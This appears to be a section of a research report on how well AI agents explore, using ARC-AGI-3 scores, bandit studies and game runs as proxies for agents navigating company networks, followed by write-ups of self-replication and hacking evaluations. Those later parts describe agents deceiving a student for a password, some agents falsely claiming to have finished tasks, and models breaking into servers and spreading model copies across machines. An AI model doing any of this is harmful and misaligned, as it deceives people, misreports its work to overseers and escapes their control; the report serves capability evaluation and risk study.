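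For example, suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. An agent completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions and gets stuck on the fourth. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%, and its score for the game is (1 + 0.5 + 0.19)/15, or about 11%. The score is low even though the agent finished more than half of the levels, because those levels carry the least weight and it was slow on two of them.

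ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level, because long runs cost tens of thousands of dollars. In an official run, the agent in the 100-action example would stop after about 50 actions and score zero instead of 1%. The cut-off hardly affects the total score but makes low scores easier to interpret. An agent earns at least about 4% for each level it completes, so a total of 0.5% means it completed at most about an eighth of the levels by weight.

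Higher totals are harder to interpret because very different agents can get the same score. An agent scores 25% if it finishes every game in twice as many actions as a human. It also scores 25% if it plays a quarter of the games as well as people do and never finishes a level in the others. The first agent explores inefficiently but reliably, while the second fails at most games. They would pose very different problems for someone defending a real network.

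### Scores from March to December 2026

At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%. By the calculation above, scores this low mean the models were failing to complete levels, not just completing them slowly.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% on 9 July. Two weeks later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for Anthropic's new model. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies, and it was not the highest. Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had beaten before.

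GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and by then ARC Prize was using two harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the Standard harness as carrying forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and summarize a conversation that grows too long. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

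OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%. Many reports compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as the technology news site TNW admits it did in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and Astra's 99.9% did not. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise for two months.

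*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter, the first perfect score by any model. With the Standard harness, it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
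| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 4 December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in its running results, without naming a harness. Some models on the list were still weak at these games in autumn. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% in October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November.

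ARC Prize bars competition entrants from using the internet during evaluation, so they can't send each move to a commercial model. To win a prize, they also have to publish their code. According to Faisal, the research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. Even so, by December anyone could download software that played most of these games well without a connection to an AI company.

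### What the harness contributes

ARC Prize expected outside teams to raise scores by building harnesses, and before release it hired researchers to try. They developed general-purpose harnesses on three public games, then ran them on the whole public set. The results varied widely between games. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

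The Duke harness lets the model write Python code to search the record of what it has seen and done. Opus 4.6 succeeded on TR87 with this harness, which shows that it could read the grid and use the controls, so an inability to do either doesn't explain why it failed that game without the harness. It still failed BP35 with the harness, so access to the record wasn't enough for every game. ARC Prize also concluded that results from specially built harnesses do not measure general progress, because gains on games the builders had seen did not carry over to others. It therefore left such harnesses off its official leaderboard.

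In July, OpenAI argued that the official harness was distorting the results. After each action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning but kept its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most 42 past grids. The sixth level of the public game vc33 takes people about 50 actions, so a model as efficient as a person would no longer have been able to see the start of that level by the time it finished.

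OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarized old messages instead of deleting them. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

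François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general-purpose settings fair if their developers did not make them for these games and every customer can use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. The headline's claim is weaker than it looks because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% came from the harder semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

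Other teams changed much more than two settings. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what has happened in the game, and use the program to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99%. If the first score on a game was below 80, the team ran it again at higher effort or with a stronger model and kept the better result. These reruns raise the total somewhat, but they can't account for a rise from 13% to 95%.

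NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that its agent system AVO had raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC Prize's games from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches ARC Prize's result on the semi-private games, but outside teams normally work on the public ones. If AVO's 100% comes from the public set, part of the gain is due to those games being easier. A perfect public score is also weak evidence by itself, because ARC Prize published a harness that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying the moves of people who had solved them.

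ARC Prize's objection to specially built harnesses doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, whose features exist for long conversations of any kind. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to treat every company's model alike, and because it believes a truly general system should manage with its own notes. But the higher score is the better guide to what an agent could do outside a test, because anyone who runs an agent for long would switch its memory on.

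### How much of the early weakness was memory

A player who forgot every thought after each move and kept only a few notes would look like a poor explorer. They might press a useless key again because they had forgotten why it didn't help. Similarly, an agent's record of moves would look much the same whether it had failed to think of a good experiment or had lost the result of one.

The causes of failure are hard to tell apart in such records. ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize traced the failures to three recurring error patterns. OpenAI built on that analysis by examining runs by GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found that the model dwelt on each move and made little progress, but it traced much of the confusion to the missing memory.

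On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol fell 87 points short of a perfect score with the official harness. Better memory recovered 25 of those points, which still left Sol about ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. Schema recovered 82. As a rough estimate, then, memory explains a substantial part of Sol's weakness but probably less than half.

Exploration accounts for only part of the remainder. Schema gives the model a method for testing its ideas, and running a program also makes planning more reliable. But Schema contains no information about the rules of any particular game, so Sol must have been able to discover most of them once something made it check its guesses. That looks more like poor elicitation than a missing skill. However, Schema's developers could study the public games while they built it, and the Duke results show how badly a harness can do on games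 its builders haven't seen.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, missed 37 points with the Standard harness but gained nearly all of them with the Provider Adapter, on hidden games. So by September, a leading model that could remember its own play explored well enough to solve almost everything in the test.

Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort mostly fit this account. With the Provider Adapter, they ranged only from 96.7% with reasoning off to 99.9% at high effort, so extra reasoning added little once the model had its history. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 17.5% at low effort, but 35.2% with reasoning off. One possible explanation for the higher score with reasoning off is that the model then does its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, whereas at low effort it thinks a little in private and loses that thinking.

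There is less evidence about the models of March 2026. Opus 4.6's results on TR87 and BP35 suggest that they had both problems, in proportions that varied by game. Giving a model the rules of a game in advance, like the map of the company network, would separate the causes better. If the model still failed, the cause would be poor planning or losing track of the game. ARC Prize makes a similar comparison for people. It estimates the fewest actions that a player who already knows the rules would need to complete each level, and compares this with the best first attempts. The difference is roughly the number of extra actions needed for exploration.

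### From blind search to written rules

The earliest successful programs explored mostly by trial and error. ARC Prize held a preview competition in July and August 2025 with three public and three hidden games. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, scored 6.71% by building a graph of each game. Each distinct screen is a point in the graph, and each action is an arrow to the screen it produces. The graph shows which screens the program has visited and which actions it hasn't yet tried from them. ARC Prize uses the same kind of graph to check its games for faults.

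Searching a graph of this kind requires no understanding of the game, and with enough actions it can find a way through any small game. Clicks make the search difficult because an agent that can click on any cell has 4,096 choices each turn and nearly 17 million sequences of two clicks. Most clicks do nothing, so the winning entry, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, trained a small neural network during play to predict which actions would change the screen, and tried those first. It scored 12.58%.

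Both programs did better on their hidden games than the leading language models did on the semi-private set seven months later, although the games and conditions were different. They succeeded by searching widely. Neither had to work out the aim of a game, because a search that tries enough sequences of actions will eventually reach a winning screen by accident. ARC-AGI-3's scoring formula and cut-off penalize this approach.

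Language models can also guess a rule and choose an action to test it. In the notation used earlier for OPINE-World, the agent writes down its own version of $T$, the rules by which the environment changes, and corrects it whenever a prediction fails. A good rule covers thousands of screens that the agent has never visited. Schema forces a model to work this way. It divides the work into deciding which parts of the grid are objects and finding out how each action changes them.

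GPT-6 Astra did much of this without a special harness. ARC Prize found that Astra described each game in its notes using a compact shorthand that it made up as it played. In the game s5i5, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of changes to two colored mechanisms. In other notes, it matched each control to its coordinates, or recorded the turn number and the player's position and direction. Earlier models also kept notes, but ARC Prize considered Astra's unusually precise and dense.

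In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code, and it built tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for predicting the patrols. Another program checked its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of the sandbox, the closed environment where its code ran. The human testers had no such tools, so these runs can't show how Astra compares with people.

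The Provider Adapter runs, which allow a fairer comparison, show that Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or, once they have understood it, to play it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected that even an AI system able to solve the games would need far more exploration than people do.

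Two features of the test may favor the models over the human testers. The score counts only actions that change the game, so an agent can reason through hundreds of possibilities without lowering its score. And the testers earned $5 for each game they finished, whether it took 30 actions or 300, so they had little reason to stop and think before pressing a key. OpenAI notes, however, that the models don't know how ARC Prize will score them either. Astra was also more expensive. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or some $340 a game, while the testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

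Some models may also have encountered many games of this kind in training. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could do this on purpose, by having a model invent similar games, solve them and learn from the solutions. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its older puzzles, whether by accident or by design. No similar evidence has emerged for Astra, and ARC Prize regards its results as meaningful progress towards generalization. But a new game would be less novel to a model that had practiced on thousands of small grid games than to a human tester, even if the game itself had been kept secret.

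### What kind of goal-setting the games measure

ARC-AGI-3 tests goal inference, because every game has a built-in way to win. The goal doesn't change during a level, and it is achievable, because at least two people have reached it.

The agent gets some help inferring the goal, because after every action it can see which level it is on and so knows when it has succeeded. An agent that gets through the tutorial by trial and error learns what a win looks like and can look for something similar on the next level. On a real network, an agent with a vague instruction has nobody to confirm that it has understood correctly, so it may finish the wrong job and never find out.

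The final score also doesn't separate goal inference from the other skills. An agent earns nothing for a level if it identifies the goal at once but can't plan a route to it, or if it could reach any target but picks the wrong one. A very high score shows that both skills are good enough for these games, but a low score doesn't show which is missing. Telling some models the goal and not others would directly measure how much having to infer it lowers the score.

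The games cannot measure whether an agent would set goals of its own. An agent that only wants what its prompt asks for can score 100%. If an agent instead lost interest in winning and arranged the colored blocks symmetrically because it had come to value symmetry, it would score zero, even though it had set its own goal and might have explored the game thoroughly to achieve it.

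## Experiments with choice tasks, long video games and open worlds

An agent can fail an ARC-AGI-3 game because it explores badly, forgets, plans poorly or guesses the wrong goal. To study exploration alone, researchers use a much simpler task.

### Buttons with unknown payoffs

In a *multi-armed bandit*, an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options called arms. Arm $a$ pays 1 with a fixed probability $\mu_a$ and otherwise pays nothing. The agent knows the number of arms, and its instructions state the goal, which is to collect as much as it can. It doesn't know the probabilities, and it sees a payoff only from the arm it picks. Its choices don't change the payoff probabilities, so it has no route to plan. It only has to decide when to use the arm that looks best and when to try another that might be better.

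*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) mainly used a task with five buttons, one paying 60% of the time and the others 40%. Suppose a player presses each button once, then always presses the one with the highest average. The best button pays nothing on its first press 40% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the other four pays on its first press is $1-0.6^4$, or 87%. If both happen, the player never presses the best button again, because its average stays at zero while the other button's average can shrink but never reach zero. For this reason alone, the player gets stuck on worse buttons in about 35% of games, however long they last.

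A standard remedy, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, adds a bonus for uncertainty. It picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average so far, $t$ is the number of rounds played and $n_a$ is how often the agent has chosen that arm. The bonus of a neglected arm grows until the algorithm tries it again.

With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 behaved much like the greedy player. In more than 60% of its 500-round runs, it pressed the best button a few times and then never again. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and varied the prompt in five ways. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when the prompt combined a hint to explore, room to reason before answering, and a summary of each button's presses and average payoff compiled by other software. It failed when given the raw history instead of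 the summary. Krishnamurthy and colleagues doubted that such summaries would always be possible, since an agent that meets each situation only once or twice has little to average.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes of weak exploration in three small versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Two of the three failures they describe are greediness and frequency bias. *Greediness* is settling too early on the best option tried so far. In a task with ten buttons and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried only 65% of the buttons on average. *Frequency bias* is repeating whatever action appears most often in the history, even if its reward is low. The smallest model did this up to 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest.

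They call the last failure the *knowing-doing gap*. They asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate its values and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

Training reduced all three failures. Schmied and colleagues rewarded the two smaller models for reasoning that led to higher payoffs, and the smallest then tried 12% more of the buttons. An extra reward for untried buttons raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The largest model improved without training. It played almost as well as UCB once the experimenters had it try every button at the start, so it could use information that it would not have gathered by itself. Developers who rely on weak exploration as a safeguard should therefore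 expect that a small change to the rewards, or to the first few moves, can reduce that weakness.

The weakness persisted in later studies. *Failing to Explore* (2026) gave models several interactive tasks with a limited number of tries, and simple algorithms beat the models on every task. When searching for the highest point of a hidden curve, models often found a minor peak and spent most of their remaining tries near it. According to a research summary in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models that reason before answering are closer to people in simple bandit tasks but still poor at directed exploration in complex environments.

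Names also affect how much a model explores. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that models explored less when the arms had meaningful labels. They did better if the labels hinted at the true payoffs and much worse if the labels were misleading. Almost everything on a company network has a meaningful name. An agent looking for credentials would probably open a folder called "passwords" early, which usually saves time, but defenders could fill such a folder with decoys.

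A model's reasoning also does not show how well it explores. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning records, but this stated intention did not correlate with how novel or rare their next choice was. The correlation became positive when the models had a tool that measured statistical uncertainty.

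These results are consistent with the high ARC-AGI-3 scores of late 2026. In those games a key has the same effect every time in the same situation, so one press can show what it does there. In a bandit task, telling a button that gives a reward 60% of the time from one that does so 40% of the time takes about 50 presses of each before the expected difference is twice its standard error. A model could therefore master the games and still handle chance badly. Bandit tasks also don't test whether an agent can discover its options, as the games do, because they list every option from the start. On an unfamiliar network, discovering the options is often harder than choosing among them.

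### Pokémon, where the goal is known but the route is not

Long video games also require navigation, memory and planning. In the Pokémon role-playing games, a player crosses a large world, solves puzzles and wins eight badges before facing the final opponents. The harness gives the agent the goal of beating the game, so the agent doesn't have to infer it, but it must still find its way and choose sub-goals over many thousands of steps.

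Much of the early progress came from people improving the harness. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's model received data from the game's memory as well as screenshots, and a second copy of the model criticized its play every 25 turns. A separate tool solved boulder puzzles, and the instructions told the model to explore. *Continual Harness*, by Karten, Zhang and colleagues, recounts that the developer kept refining the harness throughout the project. Claude had less help, and *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* argues that this made its run the best test of the underlying model.

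| Date | Model and game | Harness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red | Game-memory text and a navigation tool | Near the third gym after about 35,000 actions |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | Game-memory data, critic and puzzle tool | Finished in 406 hours |
| 2025 | OpenAI's o3, Red | More help than Claude had | Finished in 18,184 steps |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, Red | More help than Claude had | Finished in 6,470 steps |
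| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Red | Labels for walkable tiles, notes, zoom and stored screenshots | Finished |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, FireRed | Screenshots without maps or navigation aids | Finished |

The step counts for o3 and GPT-5 come from TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. Step counts don't compare well across projects, because one step can contain a single button press or a long sequence of them.

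The places where Claude got stuck are more informative. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a blog post by someone who followed the runs, reports that Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 steps in one office building. It needed a key card lying on the floor, but it treated items on the ground as worthless and often mistook the card for a character. It searched the same floors for weeks before picking up the card on an apparently random visit. A mansion with switches and barriers took another 112,000 steps.

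Opus 4.6 reached the last cave, Victory Road, in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. To get through, it had to push boulders onto switches in the floor. The post attributes the delay to the model's poor vision. A viewer disagrees in a comment, saying that Opus 4.6 often noticed that the switch tile looked different and sometimes guessed what it was, but usually dismissed it as decoration. At one point it wrote down what a switch looked like, then deleted the note while tidying its memory. If the viewer is right, this was a failure of exploration, because the model had the clue and did not follow it up. Opus 4.7 recognized the switches and finished the game, although the post describes it as only modestly smarter than its predecessors.

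*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairer comparison because all five models used the same harness to play Pokémon Emerald as far as the first gym. The fastest, Gemini 3 Flash, took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for ordinary human players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 and 21 hours. Without a harness, the models made essentially no progress because they wandered, repeated failed actions or got caught in dialogue loops. Models in general coding harnesses also lost track of where they were in the game.

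In the accompanying competition, the winning team got there in 40 minutes. It used a language model to split the route into sub-goals and write a script for each, then trained a small neural network to carry them out faster. The language model didn't play the final run.

Karten and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that models needed a substantial harness to make any progress. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* contradicted this, reporting that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed with "a minimal, vision-only harness". In September, *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reported that Jev, which isn't a language model, had finished the game in under a week by picking from lists of choices. Claude Opus 5 coached Jev when it got stuck.

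### What a memorized walkthrough is worth

Fans have published guides to these games for decades, and language models were trained on them. For *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze built a harness that gave Fable 5 only a screenshot and its own notes each turn. The model won its first badge in 1,785 turns, for $65. But its notes mentioned "Oak's Parcel", an item it had to collect and deliver, 141 turns before the game introduced it, even though the prompt had told the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon.

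A month later, the same model and harness played a fan-made Pokémon game, as qingze describes in *The Brave Wanderer*. The game was released in January 2026 and was probably almost absent from the training data.

| After 2,000 turns | FireRed | Unfamiliar fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Times the model described itself as "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
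| Repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

In the new game, Fable 5 learned the menus, the battles and some rules of the map, and after losing to a rival it planned and won a rematch. It was much worse at remembering where things were. It recognized a healing center as it walked past, but when a quest sent it there five hours later, it had lost track of the building's location.

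Each condition had only one run, and the new game's maps are harder, so the table can't show exactly how much memorization helped. The results suggest that Fable 5 could explore without a guide, but slowly. Memorization makes Pokémon a poor test of pure exploration, but it also makes the familiar game more like an ordinary company network, where prior knowledge helps too. The unfamiliar game better shows what happens when that knowledge runs out.

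### NetHack, text adventures and 3D games

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, generates a new map for each game, which makes memorization less useful. Death is permanent, so a careless experiment can end the run. In BALROG, a set of game tests from 2024, Paglieri and colleagues found that the best language model tested made only about 1.5% progress in NetHack on average. Models could explain that eating rotten food was dangerous but ate it during play and died, which is another example of the knowing-doing gap. The result is two years old and doesn't cover any 2026 models.

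Text adventures don't require models to interpret images. *TextQuests* (2025), by Phan and colleagues, uses 25 classic games in which the player types commands, and allows up to 500 steps. Models got considerably further with the games' official hint booklets than without help. This resembles the test of giving an agent a map of the network, except that the booklets also explain the puzzles. Some failures had little to do with missing information. In one game, most models climbed a cliff and couldn't get down, although they only had to reverse the directions still in their record of the game.

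By September 2026, agents were finishing complex 3D games. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that Astra solved all of Portal's spatial puzzles with 3,336 tool calls. The harness paused the game while the model reasoned and gave the model its character's location. The enthusiast who ran the experiment warned against treating it as a benchmark. Portal, too, has many published walkthroughs.

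Downing (2026), in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, reports that Astra cleared a starting zone in 40 minutes without dying. It played by reading the server's network traffic and database files instead of looking at the screen. The data already contained much of the information a human player would have had to find by walking around.

### Open worlds and self-chosen tasks

Minecraft players can mostly do as they like. Voyager, which Wang and colleagues built in 2023, used GPT-4 to choose what to do in the game. Its "automatic curriculum" used the agent's surroundings, possessions and past successes to propose a next task of suitable difficulty, such as making a stone pickaxe. GPT-4 wrote a program for the task, and a separate call to GPT-4 checked from the game's state whether the program had succeeded. If it had, Voyager stored it for later use. If it still failed after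 several revisions, the curriculum proposed a different task.

Voyager discovered 93% fewer kinds of item when Wang and colleagues replaced its curriculum of tasks with a random one. But its designers had already told GPT-4 in the prompt that the ultimate goal was to discover as many diverse things as possible, so Voyager chose only its sub-goals.

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, extends the idea to many 3D games, which it plays by viewing the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It first learned from recordings of people playing. In a new game, it can then improve without further human examples. One Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, another Gemini model scores the attempts, and the results become training data. DeepMind acknowledged that the agent had a short memory and struggled with very long tasks.

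In both systems, a language model judges the agent's immediate success, so the agent can practice without a person scoring each attempt. But if the model scores a half-built house as finished, the agent will learn to leave houses half-built. People also chose the model's standard when they wrote its instructions or trained it to give useful scores. Researchers then apply their own standard when they count the items discovered or the tasks completed.

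Neither system shows an agent forming its own goals. Better evidence would be an agent that kept returning to an activity that its prompt, training rewards and judge gave it no reason to pursue. Even then, the experimenters would have to rule out that it had learned the habit from human players, who often build things in Minecraft with no practical purpose.

### From games to real networks

Games make exploration easier in ways that a monitored network doesn't. A Pokémon player who loses a battle wakes up at a healing center and can try again. Opus 4.5 could take 50,000 steps in one building because nobody was going to stop it. If each of those steps had carried a 0.01% chance of alerting a defender, the model would have had less than a 1% chance of finishing unnoticed. Players can also tell that they are making progress when they earn badges or reach new areas.

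Other differences favor the agent on the network. It works mostly with text, so it doesn't have to recognize a switch from a few colored pixels. It can also often search for a file by name, while a game character has to walk through every room. Claude's months in Victory Road are therefore weak evidence of how long a similar model would need to find a password. The tendency to notice a clue and dismiss it is more likely to carry over to work on a network.

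Skill at one kind of task doesn't reliably predict skill at another. Karten and colleagues compared 16 models' results in competitive Pokémon battles with their scores on 49 standard benchmarks. The average absolute rank correlation was only 0.45, where a correlation of 1 would mean that a benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the battles did. Battles test tactics more than exploration, but the result suggests that no single game is a reliable measure of general ability.

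A method for learning skills may transfer better than the skills themselves. Continual Harness lets an agent rewrite its own instructions, tools and notes while it plays, without restarting. In Pokémon Red and Emerald, the agent started with almost nothing and closed most of the gap to a harness that experts had built by hand. Karten, in a later post also titled *Continual Harness*, applied it to 25 ARC-AGI-3 games, where 62% of the agent's actions came from routines it had saved earlier. The agent was doing part of the work that Gemini's developer had done for Gemini in 2025.

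## Tests of replication and resource acquisition

Researchers have also tested the dangerous abilities directly by telling agents to rent servers, break into computers or copy a model onto a new machine. How much these tests show about exploration and goal-setting depends on who chose the goal, how unfamiliar the environment was and what the agent lost when an attempt failed.

### Good plans and poor recovery

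Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals ran an early set of these tests in 2023. They built three agents from GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and gave each agent 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a set of files to retraining a language model to handle longer texts. All the tasks were meant to be easier than replicating in the real world, so an agent capable of replication should have solved most of them, but these agents completed only the easiest.

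The agents could usually produce a sensible plan but couldn't recover when something went wrong. One agent had to obtain a volunteer student's university password by deception, and it carried out more than a hundred actions with almost no human help. But it researched a different person with the same name, and its copy of the university's login page was too poor to fool anyone. It then tried to open a web-hosting account with a made-up email address, although the testers had given it a real one, and ended by repeatedly clicking the wrong part of a sign-up page.

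A second agent failed more clearly at exploration. Its task was to make sure that its own harness would restart after a crash. It guessed where the harness was on the machine without checking, and wrote a restart script that depended on this wrong guess. While testing the script, it issued a command that would have shut the agent down if the harness on that machine had not been a dummy.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate, but warned that the tests could not rule out this ability in the next generation of models.

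By 2025, AI models could do the easier parts of replication. UK AISI tested five models on RepliBench, which contains 86 tasks in 20 families. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the families, and in nine families when given the hardest versions of the tasks.

Models could rent suitable servers, handle cryptocurrency payments, write self-spreading programs, and copy out weights protected by simple security. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at banks' identity checks, and they struggled to get past more realistic protection for the weights or to set up copies that would keep running.

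These failures had different causes. To pass the identity check, an agent had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a false identity card, and some agents tried to draw the card from scratch with simple graphics software. Exploring the environment would not have helped, but UK AISI expected better image generators to help a great deal. Some agents also claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, stopped early, or refused to continue once they noticed that the environment was simulated, so a low score did not always mean that an agent was incapable of the task.

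The successes didn't require much exploration either. The institute found that models did best with well-defined interfaces, such as a cloud company's website. Such a website displays the available options and usually reports the user's mistakes, so the model has little to discover.

Scores continued to rise. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines.

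Pan and colleagues at Fudan University got a more alarming result in 2025 by testing the stages together. Their agent, built on a 32-billion-parameter model, copied itself in 70% of attempts. But they gave it direct access to the machine that would hold the copy, so it didn't have to break in or pay for anything. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* counts this study as weak evidence for an ability to replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence against it. Neither study showed an agent that kept replicating through a realistic series of obstacles.

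### Breaking in and copying a model

In May 2026, Palisade Research tested hacking and self-replication together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Palisade gave an agent the name and web address of a server with one easily exploited flaw, and prompted it to break in, find the login details stored there, and install a working language model and harness. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered questions.

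Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts (29 of 36) and GPT-5.4 in 33% (12 of 36). Opus 4.6 refused only four times, but GPT-5.4 refused 46 times, so it succeeded in about 15% of all its runs. Neither model copied itself, because outsiders don't have their weights. They instead installed a model from the Qwen family, whose developer publishes the weights. The Qwen models copied themselves, and Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a single data-center graphics processor (GPU), also succeeded in 33% of attempts.

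The table shows how far the models got, again leaving out refusals.

| Model | Took full control of the server | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

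Claude's rise from 6% to 81% came from later models getting better at moving about 119 gigabytes of data and getting complicated software to run. Better break-ins don't explain the rise, since even Opus 4 took over the server every time. Training provides many examples of these software deployment skills.

Exploration may have held back some of the weaker models. Qwen3.5-35B found the server's web application in every run but the login details in only 40%. With Qwen3.5-122B, more runs failed at a later stage, when the agent was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying. It did so in only half of the runs in which it had taken control. Palisade attributes most failures after that point to transfers timing out or the agent running out of context, the text a model can take into account at once.

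Without being prompted to, some agents also worked out that the Qwen weights were available on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and downloaded them from there instead of copying them from the first machine. Opus 4.6 did this most often. These agents formed a useful sub-goal, and doing so depended on knowing what Hugging Face is.

Palisade then tested whether a copy could continue the process. It started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and set up three vulnerable servers in the United States, Finland and India. Each server had a different kind of flaw, and the prompt contained no information about the later ones. The agent and its copies spread to all three servers in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy had to diagnose its target, so a fixed script for the first server would have failed on the second. But no copy had to search for a target, because the experimenters had set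 up every machine so that the same name led to the next server.

A long chain was much harder to complete reliably. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first server, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Palisade started each later stage from a saved success at the previous one. If these rates are independent, the model would complete all three stages in a row about once in a thousand tries.

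### Finding a way into unfamiliar machines

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) object in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* that many hacking tests give the agent too much information. Some reveal which software a server runs, or even where its weak point is. In their study, also led from Fudan University, the agent received only the server's IP address and a set of general-purpose security tools.

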